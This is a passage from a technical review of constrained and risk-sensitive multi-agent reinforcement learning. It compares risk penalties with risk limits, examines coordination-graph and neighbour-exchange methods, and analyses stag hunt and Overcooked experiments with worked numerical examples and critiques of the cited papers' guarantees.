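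The test gives little evidence of how the method would scale. Agents used rewards from up to three links away, so on this grid each agent used rewards from at least 16 of the 25 agents, and the nine in the middle used rewards from all 25. The theoretical bound does not explain the success either, because with the experiment's settings it allows a gradient error of more than 200,000 times the largest gradient of an agent's log action probabilities. The reported constraint result is an average over agents, so an individual transmitter could have stayed over its budget.

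### Regional value functions

In June 2026, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divided the problem by pairs of agents instead. A coordination graph links agents whose actions jointly affect a reward or cost. Each linked pair, or region, has one value function for reward and one for the constraint, and all pairs share the same network. When the agents act, they combine the two:

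$$Q_{\text{pair}} = Q_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{constraint}} ,$$

where the constraint value is negative when costs are expected. In the paper's example, one action has values 10 and −5 and another has 9 and −1. The agents switch from the first to the second when $\lambda$ passes 0.25.

An agent belongs to several pairs, and its best action may differ from pair to pair, so the agents exchange messages to settle on their actions. For each of its possible actions, an agent learns the best value each pair could achieve, taking into account the other agent's other pairs. After several rounds, it picks the action with the highest total across its pairs. With ten agents and 25 actions each, this takes about 280,000 operations per step, compared with $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ for a search over all joint actions. The answer is exact if the graph has no loops, but linking every pair among three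 or more agents creates loops.

During training, each agent adjusts its own multiplier based on the costs it observes, and the team uses the average of these multipliers. During execution, a pair needs only its own positions and velocities, the locations of the targets, and the messages. Training requires more information because each agent's reward is the difference its presence makes to the whole team's coverage.

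Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that each pair's value functions converge if agents' movements do not affect one another and rewards split into pairwise parts. They bound the error of the combined value with separate terms for the division into pairs, the message passing and the limited data. Their claim that the multipliers lead to an optimal constrained policy relies on the single-agent theorem of zero duality gap, but their problem allows only policies under which agents choose independently. The two-agent game with a reward of 3.09 and a dual value of 3.5 meets their assumptions and still has a duality gap. They concede that their guarantees do not strictly cover the policy the agents execute, because the constraint values are computed as if the agents would ignore the constraint from the next step on.

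In the experiments, teams of 3, 4, 6 or 10 agents had to cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. Running one trained model with different values of $\lambda$ gave different trade-offs between coverage and collisions. With three agents and $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 1, coverage was between 70% and 82%. At a given level of safety, the best settings matched or beat all five baselines, including QMIX and MAPPO-Lagrangian, though with ten agents MAPPO had similar coverage at some points. Very low and very high values of $\lambda$ led to lower coverage and more collisions.

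These experiments test a penalty rather than a limit. The limit in training was zero collisions, which violates the paper's version of Slater's condition because no policy can have fewer than zero. With a limit of zero, a multiplier can also only rise. In testing, the designer set $\lambda$ by hand, and the same value had different effects on teams of different sizes. At $\lambda = 1$, the chance that a given pair overlapped at a given moment stayed between 0.11% and 0.19% as the team grew, partly because the agents were smaller in larger teams. But the number of pairs rose from 3 to 45, and total collisions rose about 15-fold. A team with a fixed limit on total collisions would need a larger $\lambda$ as it grew.

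| Way of dividing the limit | What agents need | Guarantee | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common multiplier | The multiplier and their own effect on total cost | No gap if the team can randomise jointly | Two-robot example above |
| Neighbour exchange (Dai and colleagues) | Nearby states, actions and rewards; estimates from neighbours | Near-stationary policy, which may break the limits | 25 transmitters |
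| Regional values (Amaya-Corredor and colleagues) | Pairwise observations and messages; whole-team data in training | Convergence of each pair's values; optimality claim open to the gap | Up to 10 moving agents |

### Cautious agents in a risky team

Agents that each reduce their own risk can still leave the team exposed to a shared failure. Suppose two robots can each run on mains power or on their own battery. A robot on mains power earns 10, or 1 if the mains fails. This happens 10% of the time and affects every robot on mains power. A robot on a battery earns 10, or 0 if the battery fails, which also happens 10% of the time but independently. At $\alpha = 0.1$, mains power has a CVaR of 1 and a battery has a CVaR of 0, so two robots that each maximise their own CVaR both choose mains power. The CVaR of their total earnings is then 2, whereas it would be 9.1 with one robot on each source.

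Separate limits can fail in a similar way. If each of ten drones is allowed a 5% chance of crashing, and crashes are independent, the chance of at least one crash is 40%. To keep the team's chance at 5%, each drone's chance would have to be about 0.5%. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues give this kind of collective violation as a reason not to let each agent optimise its own Lagrangian. CVaR floors are safer in this respect when the team's return is the sum of the agents' contributions. If each contribution's CVaR is above its floor, superadditivity keeps the team's CVaR above the sum of the floors.

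A limit on the team's total avoids these failures but does not specify which robots have to be careful. In the accident example, the common multiplier makes robot 1 always work safely and lets robot 2 cause all the expected accidents. That is efficient if the robots are interchangeable machines, but less acceptable if each carries a passenger. A separate limit of 0.1 accidents per robot would prevent this imbalance but would reduce the reward by 0.5.

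Averaging local multipliers can also penalize the agents causing a violation too little and the others too much. Suppose two agents in a team of ten keep colliding with each other and have multipliers of 10, while the other eight have multipliers of zero. The average is 2, so the two that collide face a fifth of the penalty they would face under their own multipliers, and the other eight give up reward to avoid collisions they were not causing.

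## What each choice does to agents that learn at the same time

When several agents learn together, the risk each one faces depends on the others' policies. For example, a driver's chance of a collision at a junction changes as other drivers learn how to behave there. An agent with a risk weight reacts to such a change differently from an agent with a risk limit, because the weight fixes how much reward the agent will give up to reduce risk by a given amount, while the limit fixes how much risk it may take.

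### A partner whose reliability changes

Suppose an agent again chooses between a safe action that returns 5 and a risky action that returns 10 or −10, but the loss now happens when a partner makes a mistake. The partner's policy determines the probability $p$ of a mistake. The risky action has a mean return of $10 - 20p$, which is higher than 5 whenever $p$ is below 0.25.

One agent maximises expected return and must keep its chance of loss at or below 0.05. While $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.25, it takes the risky action with probability $0.05/p$. The risky action adds $5 - 20p$ to its mean return and $p$ to its chance of loss, so its multiplier settles at

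$$\lambda = \frac{5 - 20p}{p} = \frac{5}{p} - 20 .$$

Another agent subtracts a penalty equal to the chance of loss times a fixed weight of 5. It values the risky action at $10 - 25p$ and takes it whenever $p$ is below 0.2.

| Chance of a mistake, $p$ | Limit: how often risky | Limit: multiplier | Limit: chance of loss | Limit: mean return | Penalty: how often risky | Penalty: chance of loss | Penalty: mean return |
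|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 23% | 2.7 | 0.05 | 5.14 | Never | 0 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 33% | 13.3 | 0.05 | 5.67 | Always | 0.15 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 30 | 0.05 | 6.5 | Always | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 83% | 63.3 | 0.05 | 8.17 | Always | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 9.2 | Always | 0.04 | 9.2 |

As the partner becomes more reliable, the constrained agent takes the risky action more often, and its chance of loss stays at 0.05. The multiplier rises towards 80 because each unit of permitted risk yields more return, then drops to zero once the limit no longer binds. The agent with the fixed penalty changes its behaviour once, abruptly. If the partner improves from $p = 0.21$ to $p = 0.19$, the agent's chance of loss jumps from 0 to 0.19.

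At $p = 0.2$ the multiplier is 5, the same as the fixed penalty. Ghaemi and colleagues remark that multipliers turn implicit risk into explicit risk, but this therefore holds only for one set of the other agents' policies. When those policies change, the old weight no longer corresponds to the limit.

The two agents also give their partner different incentives to be careful. Suppose the partner shares every loss. With the constrained agent, a partner that halves its mistake rate from 0.2 to 0.1 still suffers a loss in 5% of rounds, because the agent takes the risk twice as often. With the penalised agent, if it was playing safe at 0.2, the same improvement raises the partner's losses because the agent starts taking the risk, and further improvements then reduce them. A partner that learns only from its own losses may therefore have little or no incentive to improve with either agent.

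### Estimates and multipliers go out of date

An agent has to estimate $p$ from experience, some of which dates from before the partner's latest change. Old experience can distort a tail estimate much more than a mean. Suppose the partner has improved from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.05$, and half of the agent's data comes from each period. The agent then sees a loss in 12.5% of risky runs. It estimates the mean return as 7.5 when the true value is 9, and CVaR ($\alpha = 0.1$) as −10 when the true value is 0.

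The error can also make an agent take too much risk. If the partner used to make no mistakes and now makes them 10% of the time, the same half-and-half data gives a CVaR of 0, although the true value is −10. Discarding old data sooner would help, but rare losses take many runs to measure. To estimate a 5% chance of loss with a standard error of one percentage point, an agent needs about 475 runs of the risky action, and the partner must not change during those runs.

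A constrained agent also has to readjust its multiplier. Suppose $p$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 5 with a step size of 1. The multiplier is now too low, so the agent always takes the risky action and exceeds its limit by 0.05. The multiplier rises by 0.05 per round of training and takes 500 rounds to reach 30. The agent therefore spends 500 rounds at twice the permitted risk because its partner improved. If $p$ then returns to 0.2, the agent spends another 500 rounds taking only the safe action, although its limit would let it take the risky one a quarter of the time.

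The agent with the fixed penalty has no such delay beyond the time it takes to update its estimates and policy.

Other agents can also make a limit impossible to meet for a time, as in the earlier example of the rival's coin flip. The multiplier rises during that time and keeps the agent overcautious afterwards. In a competitive game, a rival could exploit this by briefly causing losses and then profiting from the agent's caution. A fixed penalty has no such aftereffect, but it does not keep the agent's risk below a set limit.

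### How a moving multiplier affects everyone else

A constrained agent in effect maximises $J^i - \lambda^i G^i$, and the multiplier $\lambda^i$ changes during training. The agent's behaviour therefore keeps changing until $\lambda^i$ settles, even if the environment and every other policy stay the same. To the other agents, this looks like a change in the environment.

Suppose $p = 0.2$ and the agent finds its best policy at every multiplier. Near $\lambda = 5$, a round of always taking the risk raises the multiplier by 0.15, and a round of playing safe lowers it by 0.05, so the agent takes the risk in one round out of four. Suppose also that a helper decides each round whether to stand ready, which lowers its reward by 1 but adds 3 if the agent takes the risk. A helper that responds to the previous round stands ready just after the agent has gone back to playing safe, so it loses 1 every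 fourth round and never gains the 3. A helper that averages over many rounds learns that standing ready loses 0.25 per round, so it never helps, even in the rounds when helping would earn 2.

Slower multipliers would make the agent easier for the others to adapt to. For a single agent, convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. With several agents, the same reasoning suggests that every multiplier should change more slowly than every agent's policy, since a partner that learns slowly may not keep up with a fast multiplier. But slower multipliers also let the agent exceed its limit for longer. In the earlier example, reducing the step size from 1 to 0.1 would extend the violation from 500 rounds to 5,000.

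Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead keep the multiplier $\lambda$ out of what the agents learn by using separate value functions for reward and for the constraint. Neither learning target contains $\lambda$, so their proof that the value functions converge holds however $\lambda$ changes. They also propose, but do not test, a value function that takes $\lambda$ as an input, as the policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does. If the other agents could also observe $\lambda$, they could treat a change in it as a change of state and would not have to relearn how the agent behaves each time.

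A fixed risk weight removes this source of movement but not the others. Agents with fixed objectives can keep adjusting to one another without settling, as the mean-variance agent and its opponent did in Crawford's game.

### Risk weights in the stag hunt

The stag hunt is a standard test of whether agents can learn to rely on each other. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives the highest reward. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing, while one who chooses hare always gets a smaller reward.

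Noorani (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*, gives a full account of a stag hunt experiment whose results first appeared in *Risk-attitudes, Trust, and Emergence of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022). Each hunter gets 5 if both choose stag and 2 if both choose hare. The reported equilibrium, in which each chooses stag with probability 2/3, implies that a lone stag hunter gets 0 and its partner gets 4. The hunters do not communicate, and each learns with an exponential objective,

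$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{wR}\big] ,$$

where a positive weight $w$ means seeking risk and a negative one means avoiding it, the reverse of the sign of $\beta$ in entropic risk. (The learning rule has an extra factor of $w$, which avoids the sign problem noted earlier for objectives of this form.)

The weight determines how reliable a partner has to be before stag is the better choice. In a single round, stag is better if the partner chooses it with probability above

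$$\frac{e^{2w} - 1}{e^{5w} - e^{4w} + e^{2w} - 1} .$$

The table compares this threshold with what Noorani's agents learned when both had the same weight.

| Risk weight $w$ | Required chance that the partner chooses stag | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (risk-averse) | 0.99 | Both choose hare, reached faster than at −0.25 |
| −0.25 (risk-averse) | 0.83 | Both choose hare |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.67 | Both choose hare by episode 2,500 |
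| 0.25 (risk-seeking) | 0.46 | One chooses stag half the time, the other never does |
| 1 (risk-seeking) | 0.06 | Both choose stag |

The weight helps only when it is positive and large enough. At $w = 0.25$ the agents settled on policies that are not a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter whose partner never chooses stag does better with hare. At $w = 1$ they reached the best outcome so quickly that the plot covers only ten episodes of 100 rounds each.

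One hunter started with a stag probability above 2/3 and the other below it. Risk-neutral learners generally reach the stag equilibrium if both start above 2/3 and the hare equilibrium if both start below, so from this starting point they could have reached either. The thresholds explain why a risk-seeking weight would favour the stag equilibrium. The differences in speed are harder to interpret. The learning rule multiplies each update by $w e^{wR}$, so changing the weight can change the size of the learning steps as well as the agent's attitude to risk. Noorani says that further simulations with mixed attitudes agreed with these results, but does not report their details.

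Risk-seeking is useful here for the same reason that optimism helped two robots learn to lift together: the partner's early unreliability is temporary.

### Whether to be cautious about returns or about updates

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study the same problem with a harsher penalty for a lone stag hunter, who loses 5. A risk-neutral agent then needs its partner to choose stag at least 70% of the time. If the agent subtracts $\beta$ standard deviations from the mean return, the requirement rises to the value of $q$ that solves

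$$q - \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)} = 0.7 .$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ it is about 0.78. (The paper's approximate formula understates the increase tenfold because it divides by the payoff spread of 10, which does not follow from the paper's definitions.) Hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, so any aversion to variance in the return favours it. An agent that responds to a learning partner's noise by becoming more risk-averse is therefore more likely to stop cooperating.

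Ganguly and colleagues propose keeping expected return as the objective and being cautious about learning updates instead. The agent keeps a running estimate $\hat q$ of how often its partner chooses stag. After choosing stag itself, it multiplies its update by a trust factor,

$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\, \hat q (1 - \hat q)} .$$

With $\beta = 1$, updates shrink by 20% when the partner is as unpredictable as a coin flip and hardly at all when the partner is consistent. A few bad rounds then move the agent less far away from choosing stag.

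The paper presents a proof that this lowers the required reliability of the partner, but its condition gives that result only when the agent's recent average reward is above the hare payoff of 2. With $\beta = 1$ and an average of 4, the required reliability falls from 0.70 to about 0.66. With an average of 1, it rises to about 0.72, because the factor also shrinks the updates that would draw the agent towards stag. The method may therefore help agents maintain cooperation that already works, but it can make cooperation harder to start.

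The experiments do not settle the matter. In the main one, an agent with $\beta = 1$ learned to cooperate steadily, an agent with $\beta = -1$ learned to hunt hare, and an ordinary learner chose stag about 63% of the time. The paper calls $\beta = 1$ risk-seeking in that experiment, but in a further test with heavy partner noise it calls weights of 1 and 2 risk-averse and reports that cooperation fell to about half. The opponent in the main experiment also did not learn, but drew a new random policy at every step. If the draws favoured neither action, it chose stag half the time on average. Against such an opponent, stag earns 0 on average and hare earns 2, so steady cooperation was a mistake.

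Gonzales and colleagues provide evidence from agents that do learn together. Their version of the stag hunt takes place on a nine-by-nine grid where agents gather resources before they meet. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60. The most risk-averse ones hunted hare and earned about 20. (In these experiments a lower value of the parameter $\tau$ means more risk aversion.)

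Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner take a fixed action with some probability at each step. The risk-averse agents kept a larger share of their original return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. These shares show which agents are less sensitive to their partners, but a designer would also need the absolute returns to choose between them. A pair that keeps all of a return of 20 ends up with the same return as a pair that keeps a third of 60.

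Loss-averse agents withdrew in a similar way in the prospect-theory experiment described earlier. The more loss-averse they were, the more often they chose the action whose reward did not depend on the other agents.

### Strategic risk aversion with unfamiliar partners

Risk aversion has the opposite effect when contributing is the safe choice. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which agents share a reward but each agent's effort lowers only its own return. Strategic risk aversion is aversion to uncertainty about what the other agents will do, as in the risk-averse equilibria discussed earlier.

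In one of their examples, both agents earn 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. An agent that works is sure of 0.6. If its partner works 95% of the time, free-riding has a mean of 0.95, so a risk-neutral agent does not work. Under entropic risk with a weight of 10, free-riding is worth

$$-\tfrac{1}{10} \log\big(0.95\, e^{-10} + 0.05\big) \approx 0.30 ,$$

and the agent works. Its partner reasons in the same way, so an arrangement in which one agent does everything becomes unstable.

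Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric games with two agents. For any $\delta > 0$, if both risk weights exceed $C/\delta^2$, the agents' expected effort costs differ by at most $\delta$ in every equilibrium. Halving $\delta$ quadruples this threshold. $C$ depends on the game and grows as the agents become closer to rational. The proof relies on the fact that very risk-averse agents hardly respond to each other. Both end up close to the same worst-case policy, so their efforts cannot differ much.

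More effort can also benefit both agents. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each incurs a penalty of half the square of its own force. At the Nash equilibrium, each robot supplies a third of the force needed to reach the target. Both would be better off if each supplied 40%, and risk aversion raises their shares towards that level. If it raises them above about 47%, both robots are worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

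The learning method, SRPO, trains each agent against the imagined adversary of the risk-averse equilibrium, which plays the partner's role. The adversary stays close to the partner's policy as the partner learns, so the agent prepares for plausible variations on that policy. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, in which agents learn separately without an adversary, and gave both methods the same amount of interaction with the environment. The researchers then paired trained agents from different runs.

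- **Overcooked gridworld.** A team earns 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent pays 0.2 for moving and 2 for a collision. IPPO always produced one agent that did the work and one that avoided moving, and two of the latter did badly together. With a risk weight of 10, both SRPO agents worked. They earned more than the IPPO agents in training and did as well with new partners.
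- **Tag.** In a pursuit game like the Simple Tag task described earlier, IPPO did slightly better in training, but its performance fell sharply with an unfamiliar teammate or runner. SRPO's hardly changed.
- **Hanabi.** In a reduced version of this cooperative card game with four players, SRPO's results were more stable with new partners.
- **Debate between language models.** Two small models, with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems over three rounds of discussion. Across six pairings, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right by between 1.7 and 13.7 percentage points. Five of the six gains were below 4.5 points.

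In the debate task, Qu and colleagues also paired each model with an untrained one from another family. The trained model's own accuracy was between 1.6 and 8.4 points higher with SRPO than with IPPO, but the results tables include no measure of variation between training runs. With SRPO, the two largest models together scored 73%, while the largest and smallest together scored 87%, which suggests that something other than model size or risk aversion has a large effect. The gridworld results are stronger evidence, because free-riding disappeared as the risk weight increased. Qu and colleagues report that randomness in the agents' policies did not remove it on its own.

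Gonzales and colleagues tested a related method on a fuller version of Overcooked, in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Teams with different risk weights earned similar returns in training, so the shares they kept with a disturbed partner are easier to compare than in the stag hunt. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. When paired with partners trained by a different method, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. That result is weaker evidence about cooperation, because an agent can earn more than its partner even when the team does badly.

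Risk aversion discourages an agent from contributing in the stag hunt, where contributing exposes it to its partner's mistakes, but makes it contribute in the gridworld, where the exposure comes from relying on the partner. A designer can check which case applies by working out the agent's best action if the partner stopped cooperating. DRIMA has a separate risk level for teammates, so the designer could then use it to adjust the agent's attitude to that risk alone.

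### Comparing a penalty with a limit

Noorani, Qu and colleagues, and Gonzales and colleagues all vary a risk weight, but none includes an agent with a risk limit. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues come closer to comparing the two directly. On their landmark-covering task, they trained MAPPO with a fixed collision penalty at three strengths, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with a learned multiplier. Each version gave a single combination of coverage and safety.

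This comparison gives little evidence about how a penalty and a limit differ when partners change. The limit was zero collisions, so a multiplier could only rise, and the agents always played with the teammates they had trained with. The cost was also an expected number of collisions, so the experiment did not measure the tail of the return.

A fairer test would first match the risk that the agents actually take. The designer would train one agent with a limit and several with different fixed weights, all with the same partner, and choose the weight whose agent has the same measured risk as the agent with the limit. The agents must be able to adjust their risk gradually, because an agent that chooses all or nothing may have no matching weight. The designer would then change the partner and let both agents keep learning.

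The earlier gamble shows what such a test might find. If both agents get an entropy bonus with weight 1, they shift gradually between actions. At $p = 0.2$, an agent takes the risk 25% of the time under either a fixed penalty of about 10.5 or the limit of 0.05. After the partner changes and both agents have adjusted, their chances of loss are as follows.

| Partner's chance of a mistake | Chance of loss with the limit | Chance of loss with the fixed penalty |
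|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 (matched) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.088 |

The penalised agent takes less risk than the constrained one when its partner is less reliable, and more when its partner is more reliable. A test that changed the partner's reliability in only one direction could therefore make either design look safer, depending on the direction.

The test should also record how far and for how long each agent exceeds the permitted risk before the agents have adjusted, and how this affects its partner's return. It should measure risk on new runs, using the share of losses or the average of the worst outcomes, and repeat the training enough times to separate the effect of the design from chance.

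A second version would stop all learning before the partner changes. If the two matched agents have learned the same policy, they will behave identically. For example, if both take the risky action 25% of the time and the new partner makes mistakes 40% of the time, each loses in 10% of runs. The limit no longer has any effect because nothing adjusts the multiplier or the policy. A constrained agent that will meet new partners after training therefore needs to keep learning or to have trained with equally unreliable partners.
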